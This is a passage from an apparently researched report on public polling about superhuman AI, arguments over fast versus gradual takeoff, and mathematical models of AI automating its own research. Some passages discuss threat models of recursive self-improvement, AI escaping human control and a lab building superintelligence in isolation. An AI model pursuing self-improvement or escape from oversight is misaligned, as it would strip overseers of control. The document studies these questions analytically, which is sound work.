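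YouGov runs a similar tracker in Britain. In October 2023, 50% expected robots to become more intelligent than people and 19% did not, according to a second-hand report, TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023). In an older British YouGov poll, 38% expected this and another 21% thought it had already happened. If the two polls are comparable, the share who expected robots to overtake people rose, while the share who thought they already had fell.

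The word "robots" makes these trackers harder to interpret as AI improves. Most AI that people now use is software without a body. Someone who thinks the best chatbots are smarter than any human could still truthfully say that most robots are not, because the word also covers robot vacuum cleaners.

### Hopes and fears about human limits

Many people, when asked, say that longer life and enhanced minds are good reasons to develop superhuman AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 58% said this of "ending disease, aging, and death" and 53% of "expanding human capabilities and consciousness". Solving all major scientific challenges was more popular, at 67%.

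Respondents could call something a good reason to build AI without expecting AI to achieve it. The item about death also combined three hopes, so a respondent who wanted to cure cancer but not to live forever could give only one answer. Fear was at least as common as hope, with 66% calling the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Overall, 64% thought that nobody should build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it.

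The Institute campaigns for policymakers to proceed cautiously, and it presented these results as a clear mandate for doing so. Its interest is a reason to examine the questions about risk and regulation closely, but less of a reason to doubt the majorities in favour of the benefits, because those figures don't help its case.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed views from a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 US adults on 7–16 October 2025. About 66% agreed that using AI in science and technology will let humanity "push beyond its current limits". But 59% agreed that it will cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 64% agreed that it will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not.

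The 66% does not show support for merging with machines. The description respondents read beforehand gave self-driving cars, face recognition and music recommendations as examples of AI and did not mention implants or superintelligence. Respondents could have taken "current limits" to refer to curing cancer or landing on Mars. Nearly half of those who agreed chose only "somewhat agree", the mildest option.

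People tend to expect AI to weaken the particular mental abilities that pollsters ask about. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 5,023 US adults on 9–15 June 2025, about half said AI will make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships. Between 16% and 20% weren't sure how AI would affect the abilities in the survey. Unlike Kurzweil, who expects people to enhance their minds, many Americans seem to expect people to think less well because machines do more of the thinking.

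### The public and the experts

AI experts expect faster progress than the public does, and they are happier about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes several comparisons of the two groups. In one, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and members of the public to forecast particular AI milestones. On questions about AI's capabilities, the public's forecasts matched the experts' only 9% of the time. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases.

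The same report uses Pew surveys from 2024, which covered 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts. Among the experts, 73% thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 23% of the public. The figures for medical care were 84% and 44%. Both groups were pessimistic about AI's effect on elections and personal relationships.

The public therefore expects AI to achieve less and cause more harm than experts expect. The public's two expectations are compatible, since AI doesn't have to be highly capable to spread false information or eliminate jobs.

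The experts know more about AI, but they aren't necessarily right. Pew chose people who had written for or presented at AI conferences, and people who work on a technology usually believe in it. In July 2025, Elon University's *Poll* asked 1,005 US adults about AI's effects on human abilities, using the same wording as an earlier canvass of several hundred experts. The public was more negative about several abilities, including decision-making and creativity, and was more likely to answer "don't know".

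Americans' expectations of AI are not typical of the world. In an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025, reported by Stanford HAI, more than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore said that products using AI will profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 61% of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Two months later, a poll for the Economist by YouGov (2026) again found that 19% expected AI to affect their own lives a great deal.

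### Polls that use the word "singularity"

In September 2025 the science news site Live Science asked its readers whether humanity should let AI reach the singularity. Its report, *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, defines the singularity as the moment when AI becomes superintelligent, able to improve itself and to escape human control. Of the 1,787 readers who voted, 46% wanted to stop AI development immediately and 30% wanted to delay it until there are safeguards. Another 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% said the question didn't matter because we will never reach the singularity.

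More people answered this poll than any of the YouGov polls of about 1,100 people, but it is very weak evidence of public opinion because the voters selected themselves. Suppose a site has 100,000 readers and 1,000 of them are terrified of AI. If half of the terrified readers vote but only 1% of the others do, the terrified cast 500 of the 1,490 votes, about a third, despite being 1% of the readers. More votes don't correct this if the same kinds of people keep voting. YouGov's panel members also volunteer to take surveys, but the company chooses which of them to ask and adjusts the results for over-represented groups.

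The Live Science poll's introduction may also have influenced the result. Before voting, readers of *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI* saw a passage that mentioned benefits such as faster science and then included a question about whether to stop AI before it could "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers".

The polling company Morning Consult asked US adults about the singularity by name in a 2023 survey. About three in five were concerned about AGI and about its "achieving singularity", according to *AI Users Support a Pause As Singularity Fears Ramp Up* (2024), which explains the phrase as the point where AGI exceeds human intelligence. Their concern is weak evidence of what they expect, because people can worry about things they think unlikely, such as a plane crash.

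### What surveys can say about fascination

When YouGov asked Americans in spring 2026 to choose words for how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned", 31% "curious" and 16% "excited". Curiosity had been the most common choice in the Public First survey two years earlier, but the two surveys may have offered different lists of words, so the change doesn't prove that curiosity has faded. These answers also don't show how people feel about the singularity, since someone may be curious about AI only because a new program has appeared at work.

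Fascination also depends on how much attention people give a subject, which opinion polls measure badly. A person who reads about the singularity every evening counts the same as one who has never heard of it. If 2% of American adults were fascinated by the idea, a sample of 1,100 would include about 22 of them, too few to study. The whole country would have around five million, enough to make a book a bestseller. Book sales, search records and time spent on singularity forums would reveal more about such a group than another question to the general public.

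## Would AI overtake people suddenly or gradually? The main arguments

Argument alone has not settled whether AI will overtake people suddenly. The arguments for a sudden change give some reason to think machines could end up far above human ability, but they support much weaker conclusions about how long that would take. The arguments against it give good reasons to expect weaker systems first and slow adoption afterwards, though "gradual" in this debate can mean a few years. Much of the remaining dispute is about facts, such as how quickly useful ideas in AI research become harder to find.

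### What counts as fast

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they would last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was highly likely.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if a one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slow takeoff is more likely. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later debate, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

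Even a "slow" takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in four years, would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. It would require growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. China grew by around 10% a year at the height of its boom, a rate that doubles an economy in seven years.

Suppose world growth runs at 5% one year, then 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and finally 100%. Output more than doubles from the start of the second year to the end of the fifth, so this counts as slow under Christiano's test. But annual growth rises from 5%, a good year by today's standards, to 100% in only seven years. If AI improved over the same period, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate.

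The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people say "slow" when they mean smooth, though a smooth takeoff could finish at an earlier date than a sudden one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* draws the distinction more carefully. Progress is discontinuous if it jumps or switches abruptly to a new pattern of growth, whereas a single unbroken curve can become steep enough to count as fast. The popular picture of a sudden leap combines speed and discontinuity, but only discontinuity would leave people without warning.

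Bostrom and Christiano also measure different things, since Bostrom's classes concern how fast AI's capabilities improve and Christiano's test concerns how fast its impact on the world grows. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separate these two speeds. The two measures can give opposite answers. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in one weekend inside a laboratory, and businesses then took fifteen years to put it to use, the takeoff would be fast for Bostrom and could easily be slow for Christiano. If AI improved over five years while regulation and habit kept it out of most workplaces, and those barriers then disappeared all at once, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate and Christiano would call it fast.

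In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, found the same confusion in forecasts of AGI. They trace part of the disagreement to whether forecasters have in mind technical capability, deployment, or the transformation of society. But even people with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions.

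### Good's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers restated Good's argument, in which machines design ever better machines, with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence.

Chalmers added the condition that nothing prevents people or machines from using their abilities. A war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build such systems could do so. He thought a lack of will, or active prevention, was the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion.

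He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. The second premise rests on the observation that people can generally improve a technology once they have found a method that works. Brain emulation is an exception, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent. Good's own reasoning supports the third premise.

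Chalmers's argument does not require a sudden leap. He defined "soon" as within decades, and he concludes that superintelligence will arrive within centuries. He guessed separately that the last step might take only years, because he expected AI to run on hardware much faster than a brain.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point.

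Even if each generation improves on the last by a steady 10%, the speed of takeoff depends on how long a generation takes. Forty-nine generations take less than a year at a week each, about four years at a month each, and about half a century at a year each. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats generation time as a neglected quantity that largely determines how explosive the process can be.

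Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, the pioneer of computing, with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but could not have done his work. Both objections seem right to me, though they show only that the thesis is unproved, not that it is false.

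In his later reply to critics, Chalmers conceded that his case may depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it. As a fallback, he argued that even if machines could not think much better than people, they might think faster and in greater numbers. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project. That would take a speed-up of about 158 million times, and he doesn't explain how to achieve it. A thousand copies of a good AI researcher working at ten times human speed would be a far more modest achievement, but they would still do 10,000 person-years of work every year.

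Some critics, such as Riemer and Peter, deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers answers that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need this assumption. Programming ability would serve just as well, provided that better programmers can write programs that program even better. This answer works, but it narrows the conclusion, because an explosion in programming ability would bring cures for diseases only to the extent that the ability to find cures improves with the ability to program.

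A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher", better at teaching than anyone alive, could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen, probably because every pupil still has a human brain with a limited capacity to learn. Software isn't bound by a human brain, but it may have limits of its own, and the form of Good's argument doesn't rule them out.

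### Effort against difficulty

Bostrom described the speed at which AI improves as the design effort that goes into it divided by the difficulty of making it better. If AI systems multiply the effort by ten while the work becomes twice as hard, progress is five times as fast. An intelligence explosion would happen only if effort rose a long way while difficulty stayed low.

Bostrom gave several reasons why the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent might stay low. The first emulated brain would have obvious faults to fix, an AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress, hardware would keep improving, and perhaps only one clever insight is missing. Thorstad accepts that the improvements are plausible but sees no reason why they should continue all the way to superintelligence. He says that a single missing insight is possible, but that Bostrom offers no evidence for it. Developers have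 since trained models on a large share of the text on the public internet without suddenly producing superintelligence, which supports Thorstad's doubts about the library argument.

In Bostrom's most explosive model, each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier, much as on Tim Urban's staircase, and intelligence grows a thousandfold in about eighteen months. Bostrom defended the assumption that gains get easier with Moore's law, supposing that computing capacity had kept doubling while the effort behind it stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists have found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more on research.

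This corrects Bostrom's history but weakens his model less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years. By the end, a doubling took eighteen times as much research as at the start, but each doubling also added twice as much capacity as the one before, so the research needed per unit of added capacity fell steeply. If design effort had risen in step with computing capacity, it would have grown far more than the eighteenfold needed to keep up the pace of doubling.

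Thorstad's better objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing capacity. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

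Whether progress looks linear, however, depends on the scale. On the Elo scale that rates chess players, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already noted that an explosion on one measure of intelligence can disappear on another. Takeoff depends on how much more AI research a better system gets done, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

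### One insight or thousands

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how quickly AI would overtake people and whether a single team or machine could pull away from everyone else. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their slang for a sudden takeoff.

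Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals video conferencing, hypertext, and the first mouse most of them had seen. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software in advance would have saved the project. He wrote that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

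Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He argued that the strength of such a loop depends on how directly the product of one round feeds into the next, which he called recursivity. A computer mouse saves its inventor some time, but the inventor still has to think up the next device with the same brain. An AI that improved its own design skill would be a better inventor in the next round. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AI systems should build on their earlier successes any more than human teams with tools do.

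Yudkowsky's reply identifies a real difference, but it applies only to AI that does the inventing. Hassabis's "soft self-improvement" is closer to Engelbart's position.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that a small change in design can yield a large gain. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano responds that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI developers do try to make every version more useful, so they should find such gains early and exploit them step by step. Human achievement also depends on knowledge that people pass on, without which nobody could build a rocket. The comparison shows that small changes can have huge effects, but it's poor evidence that engineers looking for those effects would miss them until the last moment.

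Hanson also expected a leader's advances to leak, because rivals copy what they can see. He thought this was why farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations. Recent experience supports him. In May 2026, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the core techniques of AI are well known and that adversaries can match the leading systems within months. But if AI can go from human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, a team with a lead of a few months could get there before its rivals catch up. Leaks make it harder for one team to dominate a gradual takeoff, but they are little evidence that takeoff will be gradual.

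### Whether a slightly worse machine comes first

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first. That version would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the full version would. An incredibly capable AI would therefore arrive in a world that earlier systems had changed.

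A small difference between two machines can make a large difference in their power, as Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor illustrates. If every 100 neutrons in a reactor produce 99 more, the reaction halves in about 70 rounds and eventually dies out. If they produce 101 in a reactor of almost identical design, the reaction doubles in about 70 rounds and keeps growing. AI might have a similar threshold, below which each improvement leads to a smaller one and above which it leads to a larger one.

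Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent at it. The comparison with a nuclear reactor also leaves out human researchers. A reactor's chain reaction dies out below its threshold, but AI research below any such threshold continues at the pace those researchers set, and partial help from machines gradually raises that pace.

That is a good reason to expect weaker versions first, but it doesn't determine how much time passes between versions. If the slightly worse system comes five years earlier, the economy has time to double over four years before the better one arrives. But the public might see very little beforehand if the gap is only three months, or if the developer keeps the weaker system inside the company.

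### Obstacles to a long climb

Thorstad raises several more objections to the claim that growth will continue until machines are many times more intelligent than people. First, he argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence. That is fair, but it applies to Christiano too, since 19% annual growth would also be extraordinary. This burden of proof justifies a low initial probability, and Thorstad doesn't claim that it makes an explosion impossible.

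He compares research with fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

One reply is that AI won't need the years each new human researcher spends learning what is already known. Thorstad grants this a "sliver of truth" but says that easy ideas run out no matter who does the research. He's right, but his claim concerns the yield from a given amount of research, and AI could increase the amount enough to produce more discoveries overall. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

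His next concern is bottlenecks. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on thinking and writing code and 10 on running experiments. Even if AI cut the first part to nothing, the project would still take 10 days, so the maximum gain is tenfold, however intelligent the AI is. But a tenfold gain would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a bottleneck can rule out a takeoff in hours and still allow one that most people would call sudden. Researchers might also find ways to need fewer experiments.

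Physics also limits how far AI can improve. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that such limits exist but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence. These limits could be far above human intelligence. They would slow a takeoff mainly if it needed new mines, power stations and factories, and less if better software were enough.

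Thorstad grants that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore stronger against predictions of godlike machines than against predictions that AI will move quickly from somewhat below the best human researchers to somewhat above them.

### From the laboratory to everyone else

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in society in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI's transformative effects will take decades. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, and each has its own pace. Calling AI "normal" doesn't mean it is unimportant, since their definition also covers electricity and the internet.

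In slides for a talk, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, a code editor built on one as an example of a product, and individuals using that editor to make simple apps as an example of early adoption. He also compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and working practices around electricity.

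The 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is like past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. The logic is sound, since a normal technology and a steep curve can both start slowly, but it doesn't show that the effects will later accelerate.

Slow adoption also can't delay every effect of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can use AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to change their habits, and they argue for stronger defences across society.

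AI companies are the other exception. A hospital may need years to approve a new system, but a developer can give its newest model to its own researchers the same day. The adoption argument is therefore weak for AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin, even though it is strong for the economy as a whole.

People also disagree about whether AI can improve much without leaving the lab. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchanges between research and real-world use. Each view is plausible for a different kind of work. A program can be run and corrected thousands of times a day without any customers, while a new drug has to be tested on patients, who take months to get better or worse.

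### Arguments that expire

Some arguments against a sudden leap depend on the current state of AI, so they need new data every year. In November 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years after Good wrote, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in any AI system, and that people had devised every major new design. He added that annual gains on a widely used exam for language models fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although spending on research had risen nearly fivefold.

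The exam figures prove little, because a score that cannot pass 100% must rise more slowly as it gets close. The observation about self-improvement was better evidence, but it described the systems of 2025, and Good's argument implies that no explosion would occur before machines can do most AI research. More useful evidence would show how long each round of improvement takes, how much extra research each gain requires, and how much of the work still has to wait for people, experiments or chips.

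## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Mathematical models show how AI research could speed itself up without any new chips. In these models, whether it does depends on a few numbers. Some published estimates of those numbers imply acceleration and others slowdown, so the models can't predict whether an intelligence explosion will happen. They do give a good reason to doubt that growth would ever become infinite, because each round of improvement takes some time, though growth could still be faster than anything people have experienced.

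### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A stand for how good AI is on some measure, such as the amount of work it gets done with a fixed amount of compute. The simplest model of AI that improves AI is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A grows. On the right, k is a constant that scales the growth rate, and the exponent r determines how much a higher level of A speeds up further growth. Suppose A starts at 1, k is 1 and time is measured in years.

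If r is ½, A reaches 2.25 after one year, 4 after two and 36 after ten. It gains more each year than the year before, but the percentage gain shrinks. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. It reaches 2.7 after one year, 7.4 after two and about 22,000 after ten.

If r is 2, A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months and 100 about four days before the end of the first year. If the equation held to the end of that year, A would reach infinity. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called singular growth. Any r above 1 produces it in this equation, although with r = 1.01, A would take 100 years to reach infinity instead of one.

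A curve that goes to infinity could still describe AI progress well for a few years, just as an exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria in a dish until their food runs short.

### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The other letters describe how research works:

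- δ (delta) is how much a single researcher gets done.
- λ (lambda) reflects duplication. Two teams may try the same idea, so doubling the staff usually less than doubles progress. If λ is 0.8, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.
- β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, like the fish in Thorstad's pond. If β is 0.5, then once the technology is four times as good, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth.

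With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, percentage growth falls towards zero. Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to population growth, and other economists have fitted a similar feedback between people and ideas to population history.

AI gives L another way to grow. If AI does all the research, then L = CA, where C is the compute that a developer devotes to research and A is how efficiently AI uses it. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with CA gives

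dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

New chip factories take years to build, so these models hold C fixed. The model then reduces to the first equation with an exponent of 1 + λ − β, so growth is singular only if λ exceeds β.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the developer has four times as many AI researchers, but they get only about three times as much done because some of their work is duplicated. Each 1% gain in A now takes twice as much work, so A's percentage growth rate is about 1.5 times what it was at the start. If the two values are swapped, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done, and each 1% gain takes about three times as much work. The growth rate is then about a third lower than at the start, and it keeps falling.

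The table shows how many years each case takes if A starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

| Case | Exponent | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 23.1 | never |
| λ = β | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | never |
| λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The three cases reach a tenfold gain less than two years apart. They diverge widely only later, so early data would be poor evidence of which curve AI was on.

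In these equations, A is efficiency, so a higher A means more AI researchers of the same quality, not more intelligent ones. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calls the result a "labour explosion" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He thinks this result may understate what could happen, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled that properly.

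### Improvement comes in rounds

The equations so far assume that every gain feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a model before it can help build the next one. AI therefore improves in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

With r = 2, continuous feedback sends A to infinity within a year. If the gain arrives only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate rises without limit. But A is finite on every date, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

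Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when infinitely many rounds of improvement take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity. He names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many stages of a race.

Whether A reaches infinity by a finite date depends more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much A gains in each one. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to only two years, so A reaches infinity after two years even if each round adds just 1. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also keep getting shorter, but they eventually add up to more than any number of years, although it takes about 12,000 of them to fill the first ten. A therefore stays finite on every date, even if each round multiplies it by an enormous factor.

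In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in which AI keeps doubling the speed of the computers it runs on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, giving infinitely many doublings in four years. Chalmers later used the same series for his strict sense of "singularity".

If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make the chips, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months. At year 4, where Solomonoff's curve reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then rises 16-fold every year, to 512 times the starting speed at year 5 and 8,192 times at year 6. At one doubling every two years, an 8,192-fold gain would have taken 26 years. The three-month minimum therefore removes the singularity but leaves extremely fast exponential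 growth.

Ord thinks it very likely that rounds of improvement have a minimum length. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but better methods of training a model from scratch take months, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would soon run out of things to improve. He considers it plausible that growth during an explosion would first accelerate as AI took over the research and shortened the rounds, then settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off. The minimum length is his judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

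Kurzweil doesn't expect singular growth either. Ord notes that he preferred an equation that gives doubly exponential growth, in which the number of doublings per year grows exponentially. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Measurements over a limited period can't show that growth is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity by some date. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued forever, its level would still be finite on every date. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

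### How quick a software explosion could be

A software intelligence explosion would be driven only by better algorithms, data and code, with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that AI able to do all AI research could start one. Apart from ideas getting harder to find, the two obstacles that worried them most were the months it takes to train a model and the large amount of compute that experiments need. They thought there might be ways around both.

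The number to estimate is λ/β, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For progress to accelerate, this ratio must be above 1. Each doubling of effort then more than doubles the supply of AI researchers, which is enough to keep the loop accelerating. (Several papers call this ratio r, but it is not the exponent in the first equation.)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the published estimates of the ratio. Eth and Davidson put it between 1 and 4. The central estimates from other work are 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The uncertainty ranges for chess and vision all extend below 1, while the range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21.

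In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used such estimates to calculate a timetable. Their co-authors include Tom Davidson, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They took λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three fields of AI research, and assumed that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months.

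With those values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the first four take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would occur within 19 months. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen in practice because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

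Some of the inputs come from data. Researchers have estimated the 4.5 months from AI test results, and Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who publish papers in a field. That count can miss people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed. Compute grew quickly over the same years, so researchers may have attributed gains to software that needed more chips, which would make λ/β look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make λ/β look too low.

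The timetable assumes that AI can do all the research when the timetable starts, that λ and β stay the same through nine doublings, and that nothing else runs short.

The value of λ also looks high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress. Ord and Tadepalli follow the usual practice of capping λ at 1. If λ were 1 and λ/β stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The difference isn't large, but it shows that the timetable depends on more than whether λ/β is above 1.

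Ord's point about rounds makes a bigger difference. In the timetable, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every doubling took at least three months, progress would become only 1.5 times as fast as at the start, not ten times. Developers might avoid this limit by improving a model without retraining it, or by achieving several doublings in one round, but nobody knows how much either method would help.

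Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough compute to produce roughly 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily capacity by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate's weak point is the assumption that AI as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than today's models.

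The size an explosion could reach before hitting its limits is even less certain. Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated both size and speed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their simulation required a figure for the greatest efficiency software could reach. To estimate how far this might exceed the efficiency of the human brain, one of them interviewed people about possible improvements and asked them to guess the gains. The same author later agreed with a critic that the uncertainty was far wider than the simulation allowed. A wider range would give very large explosions a higher probability.

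### The compute bottleneck

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for compute, or they might design better experiments and need fewer of them.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. Extra researchers can make up for scarce compute when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits progress. At 0, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

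Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for AI. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires λ to exceed β. If σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI's help.

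They estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which would mean that researchers could easily replace compute. When they measured the number of experiments on nearly full-size models instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

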